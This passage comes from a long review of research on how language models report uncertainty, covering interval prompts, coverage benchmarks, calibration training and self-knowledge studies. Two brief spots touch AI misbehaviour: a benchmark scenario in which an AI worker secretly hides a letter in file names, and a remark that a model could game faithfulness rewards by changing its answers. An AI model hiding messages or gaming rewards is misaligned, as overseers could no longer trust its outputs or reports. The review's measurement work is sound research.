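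They interpret the settled probabilities as the model's true belief. Llama's accuracy makes this hard to accept. On one set of commonsense questions, it got 78% right when asked directly but only 50% when the researchers used its repeated answers. Starting the list with five answers from separate runs brought accuracy back to 78%. Training for coherence also doesn't ensure the right width. A model that gives the same answer with the same probability every time has no drift, however little information it has. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that coherence doesn't guarantee calibration, and in one of their tests calibration got worse.

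### A model's own answers are not evidence

A model gets no new evidence from reading its own answers, just as someone who names the capital of Georgia five times learns nothing about Georgia. If the model's estimate changes after it reads them, it may be imitating the pattern in the list or following an instruction to vary its answers. This is a strong objection to inferring second-order uncertainty from Kim and colleagues' lists.

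This objection is weaker against the coin experiments, where the prompt presents each generated flip as another observation. Falck and colleagues took care that the models couldn't distinguish generated data from real data. GPT-4's chat format labels the model's own output, so they put each generated value back into the user's part of the prompt. If a model treats these values as real flips, its average prediction shouldn't drift. An experimenter can also avoid the objection by supplying every flip, and those flips are enough for the Beta(2,2) calculation and for testing both possible updates.

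### When the martingale property fails

An update still shows how the model responds to particular evidence in a particular prompt. If one head moves the estimate by 20 points for the trick coin and by 2 for the tested coin, and this holds across different wordings, the model treats the second estimate as firmer. This comparison doesn't require a coherent second-order distribution. It can separate very different levels of firmness, but when the estimates have errors of a few points, a single flip can't show whether an estimate rests on 50 earlier flips or 500.

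Different updates now imply different widths, so we can no longer identify the exact width. For the model that moved to 60% after a head and 45% after a tail, the head implies a standard deviation of 22 points and the tail implies 16. Reporting both is more honest than averaging them, because the gap shows how far to trust the calculation.

Repeated prediction may still produce a distribution when the predictions violate the martingale property. *TabMGP* (2025) points out that the method needs only predictions that eventually settle. But the average of the settled values may then differ from the model's original estimate. If a model starts at 60% and its continuations settle around 50% on average, their spread describes where the process leads rather than doubt about the 60%.

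A single event, such as a vote on a bill, has no repeated outcomes to generate, so de Finetti's theorem doesn't help. The martingale property still applies, because it holds for any kind of evidence. For news about the bill, the property is the same as Kyburg's constraint, so an experimenter can test it with contingencies like those of Pearl's football fan.

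## Can a model be asked for a range instead of a single number?

To infer a model's second-order uncertainty from its updates, an experimenter needs several prompts, and predictions accurate to within a percentage point or two. It is much easier to ask the model for a range, such as "between 20% and 80%", but we need a way to check that the width of the range reflects that uncertainty.

### Betting prices and three kinds of range

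Yang and colleagues wrote one prompt for first-order uncertainty and three for second-order uncertainty. Each prompt is about a list of candidate answers. If the question doesn't come with options, the model first writes its own list.

The prompt for first-order uncertainty uses de Finetti's idea that a probability is a fair betting price. For each candidate answer, the model gives the highest price it would pay for a ticket that pays $1 if the answer is correct. The prices must add up to $1. If they added up to $1.20, anyone could sell the model a full set of tickets for $1.20 and pay out only $1. A program adds up the prices and repeats the request until the total is $1. The entropy of the prices measures first-order uncertainty.

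This rule is awkward for questions with several right answers. England and Wales jointly hosted the 2019 Cricket World Cup, so a ticket on either should pay out and is worth $1. If each ticket has to be priced at 50 cents, the price is the model's estimate of the chance that somebody will count that answer as the correct one.

The other three prompts let the model be imprecise:

- **Probability intervals.** The model gives each answer a lower probability, the smallest it considers plausible, and an upper probability, the largest it considers defensible. The program rejects lower probabilities that add up to more than 1, because no single distribution could satisfy them all.
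- **Credal sets.** A credal set is a set of probability distributions, all of which count as admissible. Several models, or several runs of one model, each give one probability per answer, and the lowest and highest become the ends of that answer's interval. In the question-answering tests, the set came from five runs of one model, so the width of the interval was a form of report spread.
- **Possibility scores.** The model rates how plausible each answer is, from 0 for impossible to 1 for fully plausible. It also rates how plausible it is that the right answer isn't on the list. These scores don't have to add up to 1, so an extra option takes nothing away from the others.

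### Turning intervals into a score

The width of one answer's interval measures doubt about that answer's probability. For a whole question, Yang and colleagues use a single score:

1 − (sum of the lower probabilities)

Suppose a question has two possible answers. The score is the share of the probability that the model hasn't assigned to either answer. If the model gives each answer an interval of [0.2, 0.8], the score is 1 − (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.6. If it gives each answer [0.45, 0.55], the score is 1 − (0.45 + 0.45) = 0.1. Both pairs of intervals are centred on 50%, so the model would probably have given the same number in both cases if asked for a single probability.

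With more than two answers, the score is only an upper bound on the imprecision, which Yang and colleagues define as the width of the widest interval for any answer or group of answers. If three answers each have an interval of [0.2, 0.4], the score is 0.4, but no answer or group has an interval wider than 0.2. Raising each upper probability to 0.6 would double the greatest width to 0.4 without changing the score, because the score doesn't depend on the upper probabilities.

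For open-ended questions, the score can also include ordinary doubt about whether the list of answers is complete. Suppose a model gives exactly 30% to each of two listed answers because it thinks there is a 40% chance that the right answer is missing. The score is 0.4, even though both intervals have zero width.

For possibility scores, the measure of imprecision is the second-highest score divided by the highest. If the top answer gets 1 and the next gets 0.3, the imprecision is 0.3. This measure can't distinguish the gambler's two coins. Heads and tails are equally plausible for both the well-tested coin and the trick coin, so the imprecision is 1 in each case.

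### Changing the noise and the evidence separately

To test the scores, Yang and colleagues used a task in which they could change first-order and second-order uncertainty independently. They showed GPT-5 mini pairs of strings that followed a hidden rule and asked it to apply the rule to a new string. The rule replaced each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet, then shifted all the letters by one position. They also changed each output letter to lower case with probability p. More examples make the rule clearer but can't remove the variety this noise creates in the outputs. They ignored case when grading the answers.

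In one test, the model always saw 80 examples while the noise level p rose from 0 to 0.5. The entropy of the betting prices and ordinary stated uncertainty (1 minus the stated confidence) both rose roughly in proportion to the noise. The scores from probability intervals and credal sets hardly changed. The possibility measure was more sensitive to the noise, as the coin example would suggest.

In the other test, p stayed at 0.25 while the number of examples rose from 0 to 80. The interval around the model's chosen answer narrowed roughly in line with its falling error rate, and the other two second-order measures also fell. Ordinary stated uncertainty stayed high even as errors became rarer. Yang and colleagues count this as a failure, but it may be partly reasonable. At that noise level, a four-letter output has only a 32% chance of being all capitals, so a model that takes case into account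 should be uncertain about any exact string.

The intervals narrowed with more evidence and changed little with noise, as second-order uncertainty should. This is good evidence that the request separates the two kinds of uncertainty on this task, but not that the model used an internal measure of its ignorance. The number of examples is visible in the prompt, so the model could be imitating the narrower ranges that people write when they have more evidence. One check would be to fill the prompt with 80 copies of the same pair, which should leave the intervals about as wide as a single example does.

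### Can the width catch wrong answers?

Yang and colleagues also tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on real questions. They used MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, and the questions in MAQA and AmbigQA that have only one right answer. Each test used 200 questions and five repeats. They scored each method by AUROC, which here measures how well the method's uncertainty separates wrong answers from right ones. The interval method's uncertainty was the width of the interval around the chosen answer.

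| Method | GPT-5: MMLU-Pro | GPT-5: MAQA | GPT-5: AmbigQA | Gemini: MMLU-Pro | Gemini: MAQA | Gemini: AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain stated confidence | 0.859 | 0.758 | 0.776 | 0.733 | 0.689 | 0.669 |
| Confidence in the best of four listed answers | 0.873 | 0.767 | 0.767 | 0.765 | 0.703 | 0.670 |
| Probability intervals | 0.862 | 0.771 | 0.771 | 0.786 | 0.730 | 0.713 |
| Credal sets | 0.880 | 0.775 | 0.793 | 0.747 | 0.698 | 0.598 |
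| Possibility scores | 0.874 | 0.723 | 0.743 | 0.786 | 0.681 | 0.678 |

For GPT-5, intervals were about as good as plain stated confidence. The difference of 0.003 on MMLU-Pro was much smaller than the variation between repeats. For Gemini, intervals improved the result by 0.04 to 0.05 on all three sets of questions. An interval costs about as much to request as a single number, so it may be worth asking for, particularly with a model whose plain stated confidence predicts its errors poorly.

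These results are weaker evidence about second-order uncertainty. An interval's width depends partly on where it lies, because an interval near 95% has little room to extend upward. Widths could therefore predict errors just by being greatest near 50%, as with the variance of the Beta-Bernoulli calibrator. A fair test would compare the widths with the midpoints of the same intervals, but Yang and colleagues compared them with confidence from separate prompts.

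The betting prices did best at a different task, identifying ambiguous questions, where they beat both semantic entropy and asking the model directly how likely the question was to be ambiguous. Part of this advantage may come from the wording, because the betting prompt includes a reminder to consider "reasonable alternative interpretations". On a mix of ambiguous and unambiguous questions, the product of the betting entropy and a second-order score separated right answers from wrong ones better than the baselines did.

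Yang and colleagues also compared the intervals with the models' chosen answers, which agreed most often with a cautious rule that picks the answer whose interval has the highest lower bound. This suggests that the intervals are connected to the models' choices, but a model could also choose an answer first and then write intervals that justify it. The method assumes that the written uncertainty is approximately rational, which Yang and colleagues acknowledge they can't fully verify.

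### Scoring a range for a quantity

Ranges for quantities, such as town populations, are easier to test. The basic measure is coverage, the share of a model's ranges that contain the true value. For 80% ranges, coverage should be about 80%.

Coverage alone is easy to game. A model could give a range from zero to a trillion people for four towns out of five and a range that is certainly wrong for the fifth, and its coverage would be a perfect 80%. Statisticians therefore use scores that penalize width as well as misses. The Winkler interval score, named after Robert Winkler, is:

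width + (2/α) × (distance from the range to the truth, if the truth is outside)

Here α is the share of ranges that should miss. For an 80% range, α is 0.2 and the multiplier is 10. Lower scores are better. Suppose a model gives a range of 10,000 to 14,000 for a town's population. If the true figure is 12,000, the score is the width of the range, 4,000. If it is 15,000, the score is 4,000 + 10 × 1,000, or 14,000.

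The multiplier gives the model its best expected score when the range reflects its actual uncertainty. Raising the upper limit by one person always loses one point, but it avoids losing ten points whenever the true population is above the limit. Raising it therefore improves the expected score until the model's probability of a higher population falls to 10%. The same argument applies to the lower limit, so the best range runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the model's probability distribution.

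### Obscure averages

A good test also needs questions whose answers a model can't recall. For *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) calculated 178 statistics from data on jobs, company finance and health in the United States. Most describe a group defined by randomly chosen conditions, such as the average weight of adults with diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. These averages are unlikely to appear in any training text, but a well-informed model should be able to estimate them reasonably well.

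Models had to give a whole distribution for each statistic. The prompts told them to express doubt about the average itself and not the variation between individuals, which is much larger. Renda and colleagues tried three formats:

- The model chose a type of distribution, such as a bell curve, and wrote its parameters.
- It gave the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles.
- It gave a mean and a standard deviation.

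The choice among the three formats made no important difference for GPT-4o or o4-mini, the two models tested with all three. Temperature, reasoning effort and the system prompt didn't matter much either.

The six models ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to o4-mini. Renda and colleagues judged the models' distributions by the continuous ranked probability score, which extends the ordinary distance between an estimate and the truth to whole distributions. They divided each model's score by that of a simple statistical estimate based on five random members of the group, so a ratio above 1 means the model did worse than that estimate. The ratios for o4-mini, one of the best models, were 1.01 for company finance, 1.17 for health and 2.42 for jobs. GPT-4o's were 1.10, 1.86 and 3.31.

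If a model's distributions are calibrated, a quarter of the true values should fall in each quarter of the distributions. Too many fell in the lowest quarter, so the models tended to overestimate. For company finance, too many fell in both the lowest and highest quarters, so the distributions were too narrow. In a bell curve, about 80% of values are within 1.3 standard deviations of the mean, but even for the best models, it took three standard deviations to capture 80% of the true finance figures.

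A model's stated uncertainty was a good guide to its accuracy on the health questions, but not consistently on the other two subjects. The distributions were still useful as starting points. Renda and colleagues combined o4-mini's distribution with five real observations, and about 70% of the time the resulting estimate was closer to the truth than one made from the same observations and a flat distribution. The width of the model's distribution determines how much weight its estimate gets relative to the data.

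### Do newer models give better ranges?

Ranges from the models of 2026 are still too narrow. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked 11 models for 90% ranges on 1,000 forecasting questions, such as the size of that year's shortfall in the world's silver supply. The models could search a collection of news articles from before the events. Gemini 3.1 Pro's ranges contained the correct answer most often, 79.1% of the time, followed by Grok 4's at 76.4% and GPT-5.4's at 75.3%. DeepSeek v3.2 had the lowest rate, 61.5%. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same developer.

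Most models' coverage was above 80% when the true value was between 1 and 10, but below 65% when it was over 100,000. GPT-5.4's coverage fell from 75% to 68% when the prompt asked for a range without naming a confidence level. The three models that Qin and Andriushchenko tested at several confidence levels gave wider ranges when asked for more confidence, but their coverage fell further short of the level requested.

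Qin and Andriushchenko also report that every model gave wider ranges when its estimates were less accurate. This would be the most interesting result for second-order uncertainty, but it could be an artifact of dividing both the width and the error by the true value. Suppose a model always answers "50 to 150". If the true value is 100, the relative width is 1 and the relative error is 0, but if the true value is 10, they are 10 and 9. The width appears to rise with the error even though the model gave the same range both times. Dividing both by the model's own estimate would avoid this.

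Coverage was much worse in a test on established facts. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models for 95% ranges on 400 statistics about personality, health and jobs. The ranges contained the truth only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and the amount of reasoning. Larger models did better, with 42.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5. More reasoning made the ranges wider overall but didn't significantly improve coverage. In the forecasting test, more reasoning raised Opus 4.5's coverage from 65% to 73%.

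The wording of the questions may explain part of these very low figures. One of Hobor and colleagues' example questions uses the term "a 95% confidence interval", which is also the standard term for a survey's margin of error. In a survey of 5,000 people where 30% say yes, that margin is only about 1.3 percentage points. The question could reasonably be read as being about the survey rather than the model's own knowledge. Renda and colleagues warned against a similar misreading in their prompts.

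Hobor and colleagues corrected most of the overconfidence afterwards with a method called conformal prediction. For each model and dataset, they took 30% of the answers and divided each estimate's error by the width of its range. They then found a multiplier large enough to cover 95% of these errors and applied it to the remaining ranges. If the multiplier is 3, an estimate of 11 with a range of 10 to 12 gets a new range that extends three times the old width, or 6, on each side, from 5 to 17. Coverage rose close to 95% in most cases. The correction needs known answers to similar questions. It also multiplies every width by the same number, so it can't help a model whose ranges are no wider for its bad estimates than for its good ones.

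Even the most capable models have this problem when they calculate a range from data. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) gave twelve models artificial datasets and the ability to write and run code, then asked them to estimate the effect of one variable on another with a 95% range. On both of the benchmark's exams, the ranges contained the true effect too rarely, and about three quarters of the misses were well centred but too narrow. On the harder exam, GPT-6 Astra had the highest pass rate on the questions that required a decision, but it came fourth overall because of its weak ranges. These ranges test a model's statistical analysis more than its uncertainty about what it remembers, so they may be too narrow for different reasons than ranges given from memory.

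### Checks that don't need the right answer

Some errors are visible without knowing the truth, because a model's ranges contradict one another. For example, a genus of birds can't contain more species than its family, and a family can't contain more than its order. *Testing whether LLMs know what they don't know*, a forum post, asked six OpenAI and Anthropic models for a 10th percentile, a median and a 90th percentile for the number of members in each group. Each question was asked in a separate session so that the models couldn't copy their earlier answers.

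Because a genus can't have more species than its family, each of the three percentiles for the genus must be no higher than the same percentile for the family. If a model gives a 90th percentile of 60 species for a genus and 50 for its family, its estimates are inconsistent, whatever the true counts are.

Some weaker models gave inconsistent sizes. Claude Sonnet 5's estimates were coherent and right in 22 of 28 cases, compared with 19 for Claude Opus 4.8, though Opus did better on groups whose classification experts still dispute. The author describes the experiment as exploratory and estimates that it would take more than 3,000 questions to tell the two models apart. The author also doubts that the models fully understood the percentiles, although none put them in the wrong order.

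Ranges for probabilities also have to be consistent with each other. If a model gives a bill a 60% to 70% chance of passing, it should give the bill a 30% to 40% chance of failing when asked in a separate conversation. If it answers "20% to 50%" instead, its two ranges imply different amounts of uncertainty about the same event.

Passing these checks is necessary but not sufficient. A model that gives the same answer to every question about a probability, whether "0% to 100%" or "exactly 50%", never contradicts itself.

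### Checking a range for a probability

Measuring the coverage of a model's probability ranges requires questions whose true probabilities are known. *ProbabilityBench*, the benchmark with artificial worlds, has such questions. Dai and colleagues asked models for a single probability per case, but someone could use the same cases to test ranges. The prompt would need to name a confidence level, which Yang and colleagues' interval prompt doesn't do. For the healthcare company with an exact default risk of 12.3%, a range of 5% to 20% would count as a hit and one of 15% to 30% as a miss.

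One of the worlds shows especially clearly what a range should express. An AI worker may have hidden a secret letter in a file name, and it does so half the time. If it does, the secret letter goes in a position that depends on the type of report. If it doesn't, the letter in that position is random. A memo gives the file name and narrows the secret letter down to m possibilities. If the letter in the key position is one of them, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the worker hid the secret:

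0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × m/26) = 26/(26 + m)

With eight possibilities, this is 76.5%. If the letter in the key position isn't one of the eight, the probability is zero.

The memo doesn't say which position matters, so a model has to infer it from example memos with known outcomes. Until then, its best estimate is 50%, but the exact probability could be either 0 or 76.5%, so its 80% range should include both values. Once the model has learned the rule, it should give a very narrow range around one of them. An experimenter could check the range at both stages, which is impossible for a vote on a real bill.

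Researchers can use the same exact probabilities to test methods that produce a second-order distribution. Dai and colleagues used them to show that a predictor can match k-snapshots closely when k is small and still be far from the true distribution of probabilities.

In the main comparison, each of 16 models saw 25 example memos before every case. GPT-5.6 Terra's probabilities were closest to the exact ones in the peer-review world, where the question is whether a paper will be accepted, and Claude Sonnet 5.5's were closest in the other two worlds. In a smaller experiment that varied the number of examples, GPT-5.6 Luna's average error in the peer-review world roughly doubled as the number rose from zero to 50.

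That result suggests a test of whether a model's ranges only imitate human habits. If Luna's ranges narrowed as examples were added, they would depend on the amount of evidence in the prompt rather than on how well Luna had understood it.

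## Do models' reports match their own answer distributions?

An experimenter who knows the exact probabilities can check a model's report against them. Experimenters can also sample the model's answers many times and check whether the report describes their distribution. A report may match the exact probabilities but not the model's answers, or the reverse.

Suppose a model answers 100 trivia questions. It gives the same answer to each question on every run, and 60 of its answers are right. If it states 60% confidence every time, it is calibrated in the ordinary sense, which researchers in this area call factual calibration. Faithful calibration requires the stated confidence to match how consistently the model gives the same answer. To meet that standard, the model would have to state 100%, which would make it badly overconfident about its accuracy.

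A user deciding whether to rely on an answer needs factual calibration. Faithful calibration matters more to someone who wants to know whether a model's reports of uncertainty depend on anything in the model. Because the answer distribution changes with the temperature, a report that is faithful at one temperature can be unfaithful at another.

### Can a model summarize its own answers?

A single percentage leaves out most of an answer distribution. Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2026), in *SelfReflect*, tested whether models can write something fuller, such as a sentence that puts 75% on Paris as the main city of France and names Toulouse and Marseille as other possibilities. Their ideal summary carries as much information about the model's next answer as a list of sampled answers does:

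I(samples; next answer) = I(summary; next answer)

where I is mutual information. For flips of a coin, the numbers of heads and tails are a summary of this kind.

For text, Kirchhof and colleagues measure how far a summary falls short of the ideal with a fill-in-the-blank test:

1. Sample 50 answers to a question, and obtain the summary.
2. Sample a new answer and hide one of its words.
3. Ask a second model, the judge, to guess the hidden word after reading the 50 answers, and separately after reading only the summary.
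4. Measure the distance between the two sets of probabilities that the judge gives to possible words.

In their example, the question is who Australia's first prime minister was, and the hidden word is a surname. After reading the summary, the judge gives "Barton" 70% and "Deakin" 28%. After reading the samples, it gives them 78% and 18%. The final score is the average distance between the two sets of probabilities over the words of many new answers, and lower is better.

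To validate the score, the researchers had Gemini 2.0 Flash write summaries of known quality. The score ranked good summaries above bad ones in 98.8% of pairs, and above almost-good ones, which left out some possibilities or details, in 93.2%. Asking a model to rate the summaries worked for the first comparison (98.3%) but not the second (47.3%). The score is less reliable about how likely each option is, which matters most for probability reports. It ranked a summary with percentages above a bare list of the same options in 80% of pairs, and one with verbal likelihoods above the list in 73%.

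Kirchhof and colleagues then tested 20 open models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Phi, Ministral and DeepSeek families. The table gives scores for five of them, in thousandths. The first column gives the scores for a single ordinary answer with no summary.

| Model | One ordinary answer | Asked for a summary | Reasoned, then summarized | Summarized ten of its own samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 96 | 95 | 94 | 96 |
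| Phi 4 14B | 92 | 92 | 93 | 85 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 113 | 120 | 97 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 91 | 96 | 101 | 88 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91 | 94 | 96 | 85 |

Asking a model to summarize its own answers was usually no better than taking one answer, and often worse. Four reasoning models did no better. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 10,000 good summaries improved its score on the training questions but not on new ones, which suggests that the model memorized summaries instead of learning to describe its own answers.

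Part of the failure may come from asking for all the possible answers. The Gemma model in the table gave the same answer every time to 71% of the questions, so any alternative it listed counted against it. The researchers also sorted Qwen2.5 72B's reasoned summaries by whether they named one answer or several, and concluded that this was nearly independent of the model's samples. But their figures show a weak connection, since the summaries named several answers for about 67% of the questions on which the samples agreed and about 85% of those on which they didn't.

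Almost every model did better when it could read its own samples first. Having a model summarize its samples is a practical way to show users the range of its answers, but it isn't evidence of self-knowledge, because anyone can summarize a list. People who summarized Qwen2.5 72B's samples scored 90, and the model scored 88 on the same questions.

In this experiment, the reasoned summaries by Qwen2.5 72B were less faithful to its answer distribution than its single answers were, but they included the correct answer for more questions (74%, compared with 71%). A text that names more options has more chances to include the right one. Podolak and Verma report a more favourable result for reasoning in *Read Your Own Mind*. DeepSeek R1-32B was regularly overconfident when it gave an answer and then a confidence, but its stated confidence became much more useful when they forced it to reason at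 length first. They suggest that long reasoning lets the model explore its possible answers, as repeated sampling does. In the SelfReflect test, however, reasoning made the summaries of a DeepSeek R1 model of the same size less faithful. Both results can be right, because a stated confidence can help identify wrong answers without describing what the model would say if asked again.

### Do hedging words track consistency?

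Models more often express doubt in words, such as "probably" or "I think". Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, measured whether these words match a model's consistency. They used one model to split each response into separate claims and to score how decisively the response makes each claim, from 0 to 1. They then obtained 20 more responses to the same question and measured how many supported the claim. The faithfulness of a response is:

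1 − average of |decisiveness − consistency|

Suppose a response states flatly that Obama is an American politician and adds that he was "possibly" born in 1961. If the decisiveness scores are 1 and 0.5, and the other responses support the claims 100% and 90% of the time, the faithfulness is 1 − (0 + 0.4)/2, or 0.8. The score is below 1 because "possibly" expresses more doubt about the birth year than 90% agreement warrants.

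Across 16 models and ten datasets, faithfulness was poor without special instructions, and a general request to express uncertainty helped only slightly. Established methods for improving factual calibration could make faithfulness worse. This is consistent with the trivia example, since a model that is consistent but often mistaken becomes less faithful to its samples when it is taught to sound less sure. Liu and colleagues got better results by instructing models to reflect on their confidence before answering, using prompts written by another model. These prompts improved faithfulness by up to 61%, and human judges preferred the resulting responses 83% of the time.

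The measurement has two weaknesses. The decisiveness scores correlated at only about 0.67 with human ratings. Liu and colleagues also generated the extra responses with beam search, which looks for the most likely wordings instead of sampling at random, so their consistency figure isn't exactly a share of the model's answer distribution.

A model's hedges could also track its consistency reliably but mean something different from what they mean to people. If it wrote "perhaps" only when 90% of its samples agreed, a human reader would misunderstand it, but someone who had studied the model could interpret it correctly. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) looked for this pattern in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets. For each hedge, they calculated the average consistency of the sentences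 that contained it, then tested whether this average predicted the consistency of new sentences with the same hedge.

Within one dataset, the predictions were off by 8 to 16 percentage points on average, depending on the model. When the predictions used averages from a different dataset, the error rose to between 12 and 29 points. Most models kept their hedges in a similar order across datasets, with a rank correlation of 0.68 or more, but much of that correlation came from unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan excluded them, the correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. So unhedged sentences usually indicated more consistency than hedged ones, but the choice of hedge, such as "probably" or "perhaps", indicated little about how consistent the model was.

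A low error isn't always a good sign here. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest errors of all, but the consistency of its answers varied very little between hedges, and its rank correlation was only 0.32. When consistency is about the same for every hedge, the averages are easy to predict, but a reader learns almost nothing from the choice of hedge.

Readers' interpretations of hedged answers add further vagueness. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, asked native speakers of seven languages to read hedged answers and give lower and upper limits for how likely the model seemed to think each answer was. In English, the average range was 39% to 61%. The researchers fitted a Beta distribution to the ranges for each expression. These distributions describe what readers think a phrase means. A wide distribution for "probably" shows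 that the word is vague, and it would be just as wide if the model were certain of its exact probability.

Terranova and colleagues also compared the factual calibration of four signals on multiple-choice questions. Token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed in order by agreement among samples, hedges, and stated percentages. A model can therefore lose information between computing an answer and describing its confidence in words or numbers.

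### Training a model to report its consistency

If models don't describe their consistency by default, developers can reward them for doing so. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) trained models to attach a confidence to each sentence. They had the model write several responses to each question and rewarded each response for confidences that matched the model's consistency, as well as for accuracy, factual calibration and format.

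The new element is an extra judgement. The model also predicts what share of its stated confidences will turn out to be faithful. If the prediction is f and the real share is g, the quality of the judgement is:

Z = 1 − (f − g)²

Training multiplies the faithfulness signal by 1 + Z for responses with above-average faithfulness, so the model learns most from responses that are both faithful and accurately judged. All 2,000 training questions came from one trivia dataset, PopQA. The table gives faithfulness on a scale where 1 is perfect.

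| Model | Training | PopQA | Average of ten datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Rewards without the extra judgement | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Rewards with the extra judgement | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3 8B | None | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | Rewards without the extra judgement | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3 8B | Rewards with the extra judgement | 0.85 | 0.83 |

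Training with the ordinary rewards taught Qwen to report its consistency on PopQA, but the skill didn't carry over to most other datasets. With the extra judgement, the skill carried over more widely, even to mathematics. Training on three other datasets instead of PopQA gave averages of 0.80 or 0.81.

A model could earn these rewards by changing its answers instead of its reports, for example by giving the same answer every time and stating 100%. The trained models don't seem to have done this, because on PopQA they were about equally faithful at all levels of consistency. The comparison with larger models is less informative because Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.70) and GPT-5 (0.61) received only a MetaFaith prompt, while the small models had trained directly on agreement with their own samples.

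Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*, used a training target that combines the two standards. They sampled several answers to each training question, measured how often the most common answer appeared, and converted that consistency into the accuracy that usually went with it. If answers with 90% agreement were right 70% of the time, the model learned to state about 70% confidence.

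On new school mathematics problems, this training reduced GPT-4.1 mini's calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, from 0.75 to 0.04. The AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones rose from 0.53 to 0.76. The gains on unfamiliar subjects were smaller. Training on three datasets together raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.75 on medical questions and from 0.67 to 0.73 on questions about common misconceptions, but the calibration error on the misconception questions also rose, from 0.10 to 0.18.

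The improvement mostly did not carry over to a closely related task, in which the model saw two questions and chose the one it was more likely to answer correctly. After training on stated confidence, the model's choices were about as closely related to its consistency as before, and training on the choices didn't improve its stated confidence. Steyvers and colleagues infer that a model learns two separate routines instead of two ways of reading one uncertainty signal. That is reasonable, but a model might also have a single signal and fail to use it in a format it wasn't trained on. Training on both tasks at once gave the best stated confidence in both models tested. It improved the choices of GPT-4.1 mini but not those of Llama 3.1 70B.

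### Self-knowledge or a table of error rates?

A model can learn to state good confidences without learning anything about itself. It might learn that answers about tax law are usually wrong and answers about capital cities usually right, and base its confidence on the subject. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, tested this explanation with models they had fine-tuned to predict whether an answer was correct. They trained another version on data that kept the original labels but replaced every answer with a wrong one, so it could learn only which questions tended to go with errors.

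The version that wasn't trained on the real answers did surprisingly well, about as well as a small classifier that uses a model's internal activity, but much worse than the version that was. So knowing which questions are hard accounts for part of the skill, and the rest comes from judging the answer. Judging an answer doesn't require self-knowledge, since in the same study Mistral 7B predicted the correctness of LLaMA-2 7B's answers better than LLaMA-2 7B did.

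The natural test of self-knowledge is whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than another model does. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict whether Llama would answer an exam question correctly, without showing them Llama's answer. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. They conclude that models have little or no special information about their own correctness. But Llama gets 78.3% of the exam's questions right, so always predicting "correct" would have done about as well as either model, which makes these two results weak evidence about self-knowledge.

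Their other main result is stronger. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on the graded answers of eight models, and it predicted whether Llama 3.1 8B's answers were correct with an AUROC of 0.890. A predictor trained only on Llama's graded answers scored 0.857. The first predictor was trained on eight times as many graded answers, which may explain the gap, but its success shows that a model can learn a great deal from other models' mistakes.

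This is partly because models tend to fail on the same questions. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) found that pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. A signal that predicts whether one model can answer a question will therefore usually predict whether another can. They trained classifiers to predict a model's correctness from its own internal activity or from another model's. Over all questions, classifiers using the model's own activity had little or no advantage. On questions where one model was right and the other wrong, they had an advantage of about 5% for factual questions and none for mathematical ones.

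This is good evidence that models have some private information about what they can recall, but the test may exaggerate how much. It uses only questions on which the models disagree, which puts the outsider at a disadvantage. When the outsider's internal activity indicates that it can answer a question correctly, its classifier will tend to predict that the other model can too, and on these questions that prediction is always wrong. The test also concerns information inside a model, which the model may not be able to put into words.

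Studies of what models write about themselves disagree. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models predicted how they would behave in various test situations. Their predictions fitted their own behaviour only slightly better than other models' behaviour (0.27 versus 0.25, where higher is better), so the self-descriptions were almost entirely generic. The average of the other models' predictions about themselves fitted a model's behaviour better (0.35) than the model's own prediction did (0.24). This comparison is less fair, because averaging removes noise from the other models' answers but not from the model's own.

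*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanation of its own answer was consistently better for predicting what it would do in other cases than an explanation by a model from another family that had given the same answer. This was true even when the other model was more capable, and also for Gemma 3 models, which have no hidden reasoning to draw on. Ashuach and colleagues cite a similar result by Binder and colleagues, in which models trained on their own behaviour predicted their own hypothetical choices better than other models did, though mainly in simple settings.

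Any private knowledge models have about themselves therefore seems small and dependent on the task. None of these experiments tests whether a model describes its own full answer distribution better than another model does. Researchers could test this with the SelfReflect score by having a second model summarize the first model's likely answers without seeing any samples. If those summaries were as faithful as the first model's own, the first model's summaries would not be evidence of introspection.

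### From faithful reports to firm estimates

If training succeeded completely, a model could describe its answer distribution perfectly, but it would still be describing first-order uncertainty about the answer. The settled and divided models would write identical reports because both answer "yes" on half of all runs. A model that calls heads half the time for both the gambler's well-tested coin and the trick coin would also write the same report for each coin.

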